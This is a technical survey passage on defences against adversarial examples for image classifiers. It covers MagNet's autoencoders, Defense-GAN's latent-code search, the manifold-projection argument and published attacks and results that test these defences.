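An autoencoder trained on clean images can make a more useful change, since its output tends to resemble those images. Meng and Chen show this with MNIST digits attacked by the C&W method. The difference between each attacked digit and its original had no clear pattern before repair, but afterwards it followed the shape of the digit, which suggests that much of the remaining difference was the autoencoder's own error rather than the attacker's perturbation.

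If the reformer shares an autoencoder with a detector, it can move an accepted input by at most the detector's threshold, because the detector rejects any input for which $\|x - ae(x)\|_p$ is above that threshold. In the four-pixel example, the reformer moves the image with the small change by a total of 0.07, and the result still differs from the clean original.

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, criticise the training loss for a related reason. An autoencoder trained to match pixels reproduces its input closely, so the same adversarial change may still fool the classifier. They instead train the autoencoder with the idea behind MagNet's second detector. It learns to make the classifier give the same probabilities for the reconstruction as for the clean input, even if the reconstruction looks like noise. This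 loss resembles HGD's but needs no attacked images.

On MNIST, the new loss raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% against FGSM examples made without knowledge of the defence, with a budget of 0.3. The gain against the C&W attack was smaller, from 98.9% to 99.3%. Matching pixels was evidently good enough for simple digits, at least against attackers unaware of the autoencoder.

### The weak zone between detection and repair

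The detectors work best on large changes and the reformer on small ones. Meng and Chen tested this with C&W examples made on the undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10 they raised the attack's margin $\kappa$ from 0 to 100, which made the changes larger. As $\kappa$ rose, the reformer corrected fewer examples and the detectors rejected more.

At medium margins, the change to the image was too large for the reformer to undo but too small for the detectors to flag reliably. MagNet's overall accuracy dipped there, though it stayed above 80%. Meng and Chen called the dip a window of opportunity for the attacker. They saw no dip on MNIST, and suggested that the classifier and MagNet were strong enough on digits to prevent one.

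Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) did find a dip on MNIST, at margins between 10 and 20, when they trained their own version of MagNet for *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*. They followed the published settings but could not match the original results, so the size of the weak zone seems to depend on details of the training.

A defender can narrow the zone with stricter or additional detectors, but these also reject more clean images. When Lu and colleagues added two Jensen-Shannon detectors to their MNIST system, its lowest accuracy against the C&W attack rose from about 90% to over 96%, but its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.13% to 97.75%.

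### The cost on clean images

In Meng and Chen's own tests, MagNet reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. They described the first loss as negligible and the second as small. The MNIST loss amounts to three more errors per 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, however, the error rate rose by two-fifths, from 9.4% to 13.2%, and users would face this increase even without an attack.

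The detectors probably account for only part of the CIFAR-10 loss. Together they wrongly reject at most 2.5% of clean images, but accuracy fell by 3.8 points. The reformer probably caused the rest. Lu and colleagues measured similar losses with their version, from 99.42% to 99.13% on MNIST and from 86.91% to 83.33% on CIFAR-10. Widening the autoencoders from three filters per layer to 256 recovered only about 0.1 points on each dataset.

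### Choosing an autoencoder at random

An attacker who knows the autoencoder's parameters can include it in the attack. Meng and Chen's answer was to train several autoencoders and pick one at random for each session, or even for each image. For this to help, an attack on one autoencoder must usually fail on the others, so they trained $n$ of them together with a loss that rewards disagreement:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(ae_i(x), \overline{ae}(x)\big), \qquad \overline{ae}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} ae_j(x)$$

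MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum penalises poor reconstructions. The second lowers the loss when the autoencoders' outputs differ from their average, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

A result from the theory of ensembles, which are groups of models that give a joint answer, helps to interpret $\alpha$. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) explains that the squared error of the models' average output equals their average squared error minus their average squared distance from that output. Substituting this into the loss gives

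$$L(x) = n\Big[(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{average error of the autoencoders} + \alpha \cdot \text{error of their average output}\Big]$$

With $\alpha = 1$, only the average output would matter. Two autoencoders that rebuilt a pixel of 0.5 as 0.1 and 0.9 would have a perfect score, although neither would be accurate alone. Meng and Chen chose $\alpha = 0.2$, which leaves 80% of the weight on the individual reconstructions.

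Researchers had already used this relationship to train ensembles whose members disagree, a method that *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) calls negative correlation learning. Disagreement helps an ordinary ensemble directly because the ensemble averages its members' outputs. MagNet uses one autoencoder at a time, so that autoencoder's error is not averaged out, and disagreement helps only if it makes attacks transfer less well. When one of Meng and Chen's eight CIFAR-10 autoencoders was chosen at random as the reformer and no detectors were used, accuracy on clean images fell modestly, from 90.6% for the classifier alone to 89.0%.

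Meng and Chen drew on cryptography, where an attacker without the key has to try an infeasible number of possibilities. They wanted the choice of autoencoder to serve as the key.

The analogy is weak in two respects. A 128-bit key has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, whereas an attacker who guesses among eight autoencoders is right one time in eight. A nearly correct key is also useless against a good cipher, while an adversarial example made for one autoencoder may work on a similar one. Carlini and Wagner (2017) exploited this transfer in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* by training their own autoencoders and attacking those.

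Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence can legitimately keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A new random choice for each image meets both conditions. The autoencoders' parameters are less suitable, because replacing them means training new networks and MagNet's design does not prevent an attacker from learning about them through queries.

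### Assumptions about images and attackers

Meng and Chen assumed that some function can measure an image's distance from the manifold, and that another can move the image closer to the manifold without visibly changing it. They took MagNet's high accuracy against existing attacks as evidence for both assumptions, but acknowledged that those attacks might not have been powerful enough.

Their attacker always knows the classifier's parameters. The main tests use oblivious attacks, and the random choice of autoencoder is meant for grey-box attackers.

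They did not claim that MagNet could withstand a white-box attacker, and their test confirmed that its reformer failed to do so. In the slides for their conference talk, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2017), they called white-box defence "not practical" because even a defended classifier has adversarial examples unless it is perfect.

This argument depends on their definition of an adversarial example, which covers any artificial input that the classifier labels differently from a person, however far it is from a real image. Every imperfect classifier may well have such inputs, but they need not lie within a small perturbation budget of most images. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was far from perfect but still withstood white-box PGD on nearly half of the images.

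## Defense-GAN, replacing the input with the nearest generated image

MagNet's reformer gives the classifier a repaired copy of the input, and part of the attack may survive the repair. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the input entirely with the closest image that a generator can make, then classifies that image. Like MagNet, it learns only from clean images. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes almost the same procedure, called Invert and Classify, but uses it to develop an attack and does not recommend it as a defence.

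### Training the generator

Samangouei and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that trains more stably than the original design. In the original, the discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image is real. In the Wasserstein version it outputs an unrestricted score, and the two networks compete over the gap between the average scores of real and generated images:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D(G(z))\big]$$

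The discriminator learns to widen this gap and the generator $G$ learns to close it. A limit on how steeply the score can change between similar images stops the discriminator from widening the gap indefinitely.

After training, the defender needs only the generator. The generator's latent code $z$ is usually a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its range is the set of all images it can make.

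### Searching for the latent code

A GAN has no encoder, so it offers no direct way to find the latent code that matches a given image. Defense-GAN has to search for the code whose image has the smallest squared distance from the input:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

No formula gives the answer, and a search that always moves downhill can get stuck at a code that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Defense-GAN therefore searches from several starting points:

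1. It draws $R$ latent codes at random.
2. It improves each one with $L$ steps of gradient descent, $z^{t+1} = z^t - \eta \nabla_z \|G(z^t) - x\|_2^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The input and the generator's parameters stay fixed.
3. It keeps the code whose image is closest to the input.
4. The classifier labels that image, $G(z^*)$.

In most of their tests, Samangouei and colleagues used 200 steps from each of 10 starting points, or 2,000 gradient steps per image.

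### A search instead of an encoder

MagNet's autoencoder produces its reconstruction in one pass, so an attacker can compute gradients through it as easily as through the classifier. Defense-GAN's search is much harder to differentiate through, and Samangouei and colleagues considered this the most important difference between the two defences.

Defense-GAN can output only images that its generator makes from a short code, whereas MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder could learn to copy any input. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) rebuilt the defence in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, using codes of 32 numbers for MNIST images of 1,024 pixels. If an attack adds faint static that the generator cannot produce from any code, the static cannot reach the classifier.

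However, Defense-GAN chooses its output by pixel distance, and results from HGD's pixel-guided denoiser had already shown that a small pixel error does not guarantee the right label. Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) found the same problem on clean CIFAR-10 images in *Invert and Defend*, a follow-up that shares two authors with Defense-GAN. They trained an encoder on generated images to recover the random codes that produced them, then started the search from the encoder's estimate. The table compares this with a search from random codes.

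| Method | Mean squared pixel error | Accuracy on the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Search from random codes, 200 steps | 0.03 | 44% |
| Encoder alone | 0.10 | 59% |
| Encoder, then 200 search steps | 0.08 | 59% |

The plain search produced reconstructions whose pixels were closest to the input, but the classifier labelled fewer of them correctly. Training the encoder with a discriminator had favoured realistic images over exact matches.

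### The effect of more steps and more restarts

Samangouei and colleagues varied $L$ and $R$ on MNIST, using clean digits and FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3. They made the adversarial examples on a substitute network, so this was a black-box attack. They trained the classifier on reconstructed digits.

| Steps, L | Restarts, R | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
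| 100 | 10 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 10 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 10 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

More steps kept improving accuracy on clean digits, but accuracy under attack levelled off between 400 and 800 steps and then fell to 90.8%. That drop is several times the variation the paper reports for these figures. The pattern is less clear on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Accuracy under attack rose from 40.4% at 25 steps to 55.2% at 800, and the drop to 53.4% at 1,600 is within the reported variation.

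Restarts mattered even more. With a single random start, the system misclassified three in ten clean digits. If each search succeeded independently 70% of the time and the defence always recognised a success, accuracy would be about 91% with two searches and 99.8% with five. Measured accuracy was 86.2% and 95.2%, so some digits must be harder to reconstruct than others, or the closest reconstruction must sometimes show the wrong digit.

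With the same total of 2,000 gradient steps, 20 short searches gave higher accuracy than 10 longer ones, both on clean digits (99.7% versus 98.6%) and under attack (94.6% versus 92.1%). Restarts give the search more chances to find the right general shape, while extra steps refine a shape it has already found.

The random starts also make the output unpredictable. Jalal and colleagues point out that with only 200 steps, repeated runs on the same image can produce quite different reconstructions.

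### Why too exact a search restores the attack

The search fits the generated image to the sum of the original image and the attacker's change, $x + \delta$, without separating the two. If the generator can reproduce part of $\delta$, doing so lowers the error. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the fall in accuracy at high $L$ to this effect.

A simplified generator shows why stopping early can help. Suppose it makes two-pixel images from two latent numbers, with the first pixel equal to $z_1$ and the second to $0.1 z_2$. The search starts with both numbers at zero and uses a step size of 0.25. Each step halves the remaining error in the first pixel but reduces the error in the second by only 0.5%, because the second pixel barely changes when $z_2$ does.

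| Steps | First pixel reproduced | Second pixel reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 5% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 39% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

If the first pixel holds the shape of the digit and the second holds the attacker's change, ten steps recover the digit and leave out 95% of the attack. After 1,000 steps, the reconstruction includes nearly all of the attack. A clean image may have real detail in the second pixel that stopping early would lose, so more steps help when there is no attack.

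Real generators are not linear, but broad shapes probably respond more strongly to the latent code than faint patterns do. If so, Defense-GAN can remove an attack in two ways. The generator cannot produce some adversarial changes however long the search runs, and the search stops before reproducing others that it could reproduce with more steps.

### Running time

The time per image grows in proportion to the number of steps $L$, because each step depends on the one before. On a single GeForce GTX Titan X, a reconstruction with 10 restarts averaged 0.09 seconds at 25 steps, 0.34 seconds at 100 and 0.68 seconds at 200. At this rate, the 1,600-step search would take more than five seconds. Restarts are independent, so a GPU can run them in parallel. At 200 steps, going from one restart to 20 raised the average time only from 0.54 to 0.83 seconds.

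Samangouei and colleagues considered these times acceptable for most applications. In their follow-up, Lin and colleagues called the search "extremely slow in practice" and said it scales poorly to deeper generators. They started from the encoder's output, so they could run the search once, with far fewer steps in total. This also raised accuracy on clean images from 81% to 88% on Fashion-MNIST and from 89% to 93% on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces.

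### Reconstruction error as a detector

The search also provides a way to detect attacks. Clean images should lie closer to the generator's range than adversarial ones, so the defender can flag an input if

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 > \theta$$

for some threshold $\theta$. MagNet's first detector works in the same way with an autoencoder. Defense-GAN's reported accuracy does not depend on the detector, however, whereas MagNet counts a rejected adversarial example as a success.

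Samangouei and colleagues tested the detector on FGSM examples from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It worked best with many steps and restarts, which reduce the error on clean images. When the perturbations were very small, it could not catch attacks without also flagging many clean images. Squaring the error makes small attacks even harder to detect. A change of 0.3 in each of MNIST's 784 pixels has a squared length of about 71, but a change of 0.1 has one of only about 8, which is easier to confuse with the generator's own errors.

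Lin and colleagues later measured detection on four datasets. They scored each image by the distance between the classifier's internal responses to the image and to its reconstruction, because they considered squared pixel error a poor measure of the difference between two images. They designed the attacks against the classifier alone. The table shows the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

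| Dataset | FGSM budget | FGSM | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.031 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Detection was nearly perfect on digits but weak on CIFAR-10, where the generator reconstructs even clean images badly. The FGSM budgets also differ, so the type of image does not explain the whole gap between the first two rows and the last two.

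### Two ways to train the classifier

The defender can train the classifier on the original images or on their reconstructions. If the generator reproduced every clean image exactly, the choice would make no difference. On MNIST, with 10 restarts, the accuracies of the two classifiers were within about two points of each other at every number of steps, with and without an attack.

Training on reconstructions helped much more on Fashion-MNIST, especially when the search was poor. With one start and 100 steps, a classifier trained on reconstructions labelled 84% of clean images correctly, compared with 56% for one trained on originals. The first classifier had presumably learned to recognise images despite the search's typical errors.

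This version is less convenient. Samangouei and colleagues present Defense-GAN as an addition to any existing classifier, with no retraining needed if the generator is good enough, but in all their white-box tests they used a classifier trained on reconstructions. Training such a classifier also requires running the search on the training images, and they warn in the instructions for their code that this takes a while if $L$ is large. At 0.68 seconds each, 50,000 images would take more than nine hours if the processor handled them one at a time.

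### Whether the generator covers the data

Defense-GAN can preserve a clean image only if the generator can produce something close to it. Samangouei and colleagues support this assumption with a proof about ideally trained GANs, but they warn that real GANs are hard to train and that a poorly trained one lowers accuracy on both clean and adversarial images.

Most of the tests in the Defense-GAN paper used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. An appendix adds tests on CelebA, where the classifier had to identify a person's gender from a 64-by-64-pixel image. None of these tasks requires the generator to produce images as varied as photographs of different objects.

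Lin and colleagues later measured how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell from 99% to 98% on MNIST, from 92% to 81% on Fashion-MNIST and from 97% to 89% on CelebA. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 95% to 44%, so the defended system misclassifies more than half of ordinary images. That makes the defence unusable on CIFAR-10, however well it stops attacks.

The Fashion-MNIST result conflicts with the original paper, which reports up to 96.4% accuracy on clean images with 1,600 steps. That is higher than the 93.5% of the best undefended classifier in the same paper, which is surprising because the procedure discards information about the image. The later figure of 81% is a more cautious estimate of accuracy on clean images.

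Even a generator that covers the data may have latent codes that produce unnatural images, and Defense-GAN's search does nothing to avoid them. In *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022) added a penalty for codes that would have been unlikely during training. Their system runs the search once for each class, using a generator that takes the class as an input, and picks the class with the lowest combined error and penalty, so it needs no separate classifier. The penalty raised the system's accuracy on clean MNIST digits from 86.7% to 97.5%. This suggests that, at least in their system, pixel distance alone often leads the search to implausible codes.

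### Whether the defence is independent of the attack

Samangouei and colleagues describe Defense-GAN as a defence against any attack, because it assumes nothing about how the attacker works. The need to choose $L$ weakens this claim. On clean MNIST digits, 1,600 steps worked best, and only tests with adversarial examples showed that 400 or 800 were safer. The best value might differ for another attack. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ and $R$ are critical and may be hard to tune without knowledge of the attack.

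### The claim that the search blocks gradients

Samangouei and colleagues also claimed security against white-box attackers. The claim depends on how hard it is to calculate a pixel's effect on the final latent code. It does not depend on keeping the random starting codes secret, because they gave these to the attacker and noticed little difference.

To calculate this exactly, an attacker has to unroll the search, treating its $L$ steps as $L$ layers of one long network. Differentiating a single step gives

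$$\frac{dz^{t+1}}{dx} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{dz^t}{dx} - \eta M_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $H_t$ holds the second derivatives of the squared error with respect to the latent code, and $M_t$ describes how the gradient that guides the search changes with the input. The attacker has to repeat this calculation at every step, and Samangouei and colleagues argued that it becomes "increasingly prohibitive" as $L$ grows.

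As evidence, they reported that one MNIST classifier's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200. But longer searches also reconstruct clean digits better. In the earlier table, which is for a different classifier, accuracy without an attack rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range. Better reconstruction could therefore explain most or all of the improvement under attack.

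Alirezaei and Tasdizen give another reason why gradients are a poor guide for the attacker. Many different inputs share the same nearest generated image, so most small changes to the input hardly affect what the classifier receives. But if an attacker changes the input in a way that the generator can reproduce, the nearest image changes too.

Chen and colleagues agreed that unrolling the whole search is impractical even at about 50 steps, but showed that an attacker does not need to. In the formula above, each later step multiplies an earlier step's contribution by $I - \eta H_t$. Near the solution these factors usually shrink that contribution, so the last few steps account for much of the gradient. Chen and colleagues ran the search normally, moved back a short way from its answer, and differentiated through only five steps. This was enough for a successful white-box attack.

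The follow-up by Lin and colleagues suggests that the search had become partly a security measure. On CIFAR-10, adding 200 search steps after the encoder did not change the accuracy of 59%, but they kept the steps because these "offer security against common end-to-end attacks".

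## Why projection onto learned data should help, and where the argument fails

A search that is hard to differentiate may slow an attacker down, but it doesn't explain why the classifier should label the cleaned image correctly. The usual explanation is geometric and has four premises:

1. Natural images lie on or near a manifold that is much thinner than the space of all images.
2. Adversarial examples lie off this manifold.
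3. A learned model can find the point on the manifold nearest to a given input.
4. The classifier gives the right answer at that point.

MagNet and Defense-GAN both rely on the idea that attacks push images away from the natural image manifold, and newer purification methods still do. *ZeroPur* (2024), for example, assumes that attacked images lie well away from the manifold and tries to move them back.

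### What supports each premise

Measurements support the idea that images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent ways, although each image has 3,072 pixel values. The estimation method tends to give values that are too low, but a second measure, based on how the images' variance is spread across directions, gave about 10.

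Projection looks promising because it should remove most of a random change to an image. If the manifold were a flat 20-dimensional surface in a 3072-dimensional input space, projecting a random change onto it would keep only about $\sqrt{20/3072}$, or 8%, of the change's length. This estimate doesn't carry over to adversarial changes, because attackers don't choose them at random.

In MagNet, adversarial examples lie off the manifold largely by definition. Meng and Chen count an input as adversarial only if it does not occur naturally, and they take the manifold to consist of the naturally occurring inputs. They treat mistakes on natural inputs as ordinary test errors, and argue that an attacker would have to collect and label many images to find them, which takes a lot of labour. They state two assumptions, that a defence can measure an input's distance to the manifold and that it can move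 the input closer, but these do not guarantee that the classifier is right at the nearby point the defence finds.

Defense-GAN comes with some theory about how well a generator can learn the data. Lemma 1 of Samangouei and colleagues states that a Wasserstein GAN reaches its optimum only when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. The proof writes the quantity that the two networks compete over as

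$$\int \big(p_{\text{data}}(x) - p_g(x)\big)\, D(x)\, dx$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probability densities of real and generated images. The best discriminator in this proof outputs 1 wherever real images are at least as likely as generated ones, and 0 elsewhere. The integral then adds up every shortfall in the generator's output, and the generator can bring it to zero only by matching the real distribution.

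The lemma fits awkwardly with the manifold picture because it allows the two distributions to differ on a set of zero volume. A surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it has zero volume, so if natural images lay exactly on such a surface, the lemma would allow the distributions to differ on all of them. The conclusion still holds for the true Wasserstein distance, which is zero only for identical distributions, but the lemma's proof doesn't establish it.

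Samangouei and colleagues also cite a limit that deals with reconstruction directly. If the networks have enough capacity and training converges, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_z \|G_t(z) - x\|_2\Big] \to 0$$

where $G_t$ is the generator after $t$ training steps and $x$ is a clean image. On average, then, the generator can come arbitrarily close to a clean image, so the defence should leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. They offer the removal of adversarial noise only as a hypothesis.

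Neither result shows that the classifier is right on every image the projection might produce. At best, the classifier keeps its usual accuracy, but that is an average over images that were not chosen to fool it, and an attacker can search for the nearby point where the classifier does worst.

HGD does not use the manifold argument. Liao and colleagues contrast it with MagNet, which they say relies on the difference between the manifolds of clean and adversarial examples. HGD's loss measures the classifier's response, so the method is in effect an attempt to learn the fourth premise from examples, and its success does not depend on where adversarial examples lie.

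### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all natural images lie on the horizontal axis, where $x_2 = 0$. The true class is positive whenever $x_1 > -0.5$. The classifier has learned a slightly different rule:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x_1 + 10\,x_2)$$

On the axis, the classifier switches class at 0 instead of −0.5. It also gives a large weight to $x_2$, which never varied in its training data. A perfect projection sets $x_2$ to zero. Every input in the table belongs to the positive class, so a negative score is an error.

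| Input | How the attacker made it | Score without projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Clean image | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −0.2) | Moved (1, 0) by (0, −0.2) | −1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0) | Clean image | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (−0.1, 0) | Moved (0.1, 0) by (−0.2, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (−0.1, 0.2) | Moved (0.1, 0) by (−0.2, 0.2) | 1.9 | −0.1 |

Moving (1, 0) straight down takes it off the axis and causes a misclassification, which projection corrects. Moving (0.1, 0) to the left also causes a misclassification, but the result is still on the axis, so projection does not change it. In the last row, projection turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

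Projection still helps a good deal here. It forces the attacker to move (1, 0) one unit to the left to fool the classifier, whereas the shortest change that works without projection has a length of about 0.1, nearly all of it vertical. If the classifier also switched class at −0.5 on the axis, projection would correct every error. Projection fails in this example only because the classifier is wrong on part of the manifold.

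Real manifolds are also curved, so even a perfect projection could return an image of another class. If an attacker moves a natural image by $\varepsilon$, the nearest point on the manifold is at most $\varepsilon$ from the altered image, and so up to $2\varepsilon$ from the original. Images of another class may lie within that distance.

### The cleaned system as another classifier

The example illustrates Meng and Chen's point that $f(g(x))$ is another imperfect classifier. To make adversarial examples negligible, it would have to match human judgement on almost all inputs off the manifold, and they saw no evidence that anyone would soon find such a classifier.

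The cleaner rearranges the errors. The combined system is wrong on exactly those inputs that $g$ sends to a point where $f$ is wrong. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier's errors on the axis fill the segment between −0.5 and 0. After projection, they fill the vertical strip above and below that segment, while the errors elsewhere disappear. Whether this makes an attack harder depends on how close the remaining errors are to ordinary images, which researchers can measure.

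### A perfect projector on MNIST

Athalye and colleagues measured it for Defense-GAN on MNIST. They assumed a perfect projector, which would return any image that the generator can make unchanged. To fool such a system, an attacker only needs a generated image that is close to the original digit and that the classifier gets wrong. They searched for one by solving

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

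where $\ell$ is low when the classifier makes a mistake and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. The search began at the latent code whose image was closest to $x$ and ran for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per digit. Because it worked on the latent code directly, it never had to differentiate through Defense-GAN's own search.

The attack succeeded every time against a classifier with 99.3% accuracy on clean digits. The average L2 change was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. Athalye and colleagues give the ratio as 1.46 (1.42 from the rounded figures). As total Euclidean distances, the two changes are about 2.1 and 1.45.

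So even perfect projection would have increased the size of the changes an attacker needed by less than 50%, compared with a tenfold increase in the two-dimensional example. The classifier was almost as easy to fool with generated digits as with arbitrary changes to the pixels. The experiment also weakens Meng and Chen's argument that errors on natural-looking inputs take too much work to find, because an attacker with a generator can start from an image whose label is known and follow gradients to such an error.

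Some of these generated digits may lie off the true manifold of natural digits, since a generator can also produce odd shapes between two digits. This doesn't help the defence, because it projects onto the generator's outputs and has no access to the true manifold.

The real Defense-GAN does not project perfectly, and these examples did not fool it. Its search often moves an image that is already in the generator's range away from it, so Athalye and colleagues needed a different attack for the real system. Errors in the search protected it against these examples, and that benefit does not follow from the manifold argument.

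A more accurate search or a better generator would bring the system closer to the perfect projector. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) reports that searching a GAN's latent codes often gives blurred or unclear images, and suggests that the restricted latent space may be the cause. Better generators could reduce this problem, but they would not correct the classifier's mistakes on images they reproduce faithfully.

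### How common on-manifold errors are

MNIST's true manifold is unknown, so experiments on it can't settle whether adversarial examples exist on the manifold itself. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used artificial data whose manifold is known exactly. The classes are concentric spheres, so a point's distance from the centre determines its class. They ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its sphere. Any error found this way is on the manifold and has the same true class as the starting point, so projection onto the manifold could not repair it.

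For real images, researchers have to approximate the manifold, and their results differ. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) searched the latent codes of a separate generative model for each class. They found on-manifold adversarial examples on every dataset they tried, but these were much harder to obtain than ordinary ones, which left the manifold.

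*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) supports the same view with two modified PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. One could only move along a flat local approximation of the manifold, and the other could only move away from it. The off-manifold attack needed much smaller changes than the on-manifold attack, and only slightly larger ones than an unrestricted attack. To get a plane classified as a bird, the on-manifold attack coloured the plane and shortened its wings, while the off-manifold attack added faint noise around it.

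These results give some support to the premise that adversarial examples tend to lie off the manifold. The easiest attacks leave the manifold, and attacks along it may have to alter what the picture shows. But *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that, on real datasets, on-manifold examples succeeded more often than off-manifold ones against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The studies approximate the manifold differently, so part of the disagreement may come from where each places its boundary.

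The newest measurements help explain why off-manifold errors are so common. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, and most looked like noise. A region that extends in so many directions will pass close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions tended to be more robust, but even the most robust had an average dimension of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure.

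Projection would remove most of these spare directions, but the measurements don't show how often the classifier is wrong within the few that remain. An attacker facing a perfect projector would search there.

### A bound over pairs of latent codes

Jalal and colleagues turned this into a condition that a classifier would have to meet. Their Invert and Classify procedure projects an input onto the generator's range and rejects it if the projection is at least a distance $\eta$ away. Suppose the procedure accepts both a real image $x$ and an attacked copy $x'$, and projects them to $G(z)$ and $G(z')$. Three distances are then limited:

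- from $G(z)$ to $x$, at most $\eta$;
- from $x$ to $x'$, at most the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$;
- from $x'$ to $G(z')$, at most $\eta$.

By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through other points, so

$$\|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le \eta + \varepsilon + \eta = 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

Every successful attack therefore corresponds to two generated images, at most $2\eta + \varepsilon$ apart, that the classifier labels differently. Jalal and colleagues search for the pair on which the classifier's outputs $C$ disagree most:

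$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; L\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

If the outputs agree even for the worst pair, no attack within the budget can change the system's answer. This holds even if the search for latent codes is imperfect, as long as it returns images within $\eta$ of its inputs. The system could still give both images the same wrong answer.

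The reverse does not follow, because a pair with different labels may not be close to any real image and so may not correspond to a usable attack. The condition also becomes very strict if the generator is poor. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$ and $\eta = 1$, it covers pairs up to 3.5 apart, and most of that distance comes from the generator's error. A failed search does not prove that no bad pair exists, because gradient methods can miss the worst one. In practice, the formula gives an attack but not the kind of guarantee that randomised smoothing provides.

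On CelebA, 93% of the pairs that Jalal and colleagues found met their distance limit, and the gender classifier labelled the two faces differently in 57% of those. The faces often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair or wider eyes. None of these pairs changed the complete system's output, which Jalal and colleagues attribute to its imperfect projection, as with the MNIST examples.

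### Using the generator to train the classifier

Since the weakness lies in the classifier, Jalal and colleagues used the generator to improve the classifier instead of filtering its inputs. Their Robust Manifold Defense chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mu \max_{z,\,z'} L\big(C_\theta(G(z)),\, C_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\, C_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

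The first term penalises disagreement on the worst pair of generated images, the second is the ordinary training loss, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. The two images in a pair may now be up to $2\eta + 2\varepsilon$ apart, because without a rejection step an attacked image can be $\eta + \varepsilon$ from its projection, which adds another $\varepsilon$ to the distance.

Their MNIST experiment used a simpler procedure. They started with an adversarially trained classifier and a variational autoencoder, whose decoder can also make new images from random codes. They found 50 pairs, took one training step to reduce the disagreement on them, and then ran five passes of ordinary adversarial training. They repeated this about ten times. Too many generated pairs could make the classifier fit the generator's flaws and guess at random.

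The table gives the 2019 results under white-box PGD with 40 steps. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. All three classifiers were trained with an L2 budget of 1.5 and received the test images without projection.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 1.5 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
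| Robust Manifold Defense | 96.26% | 95.21% |

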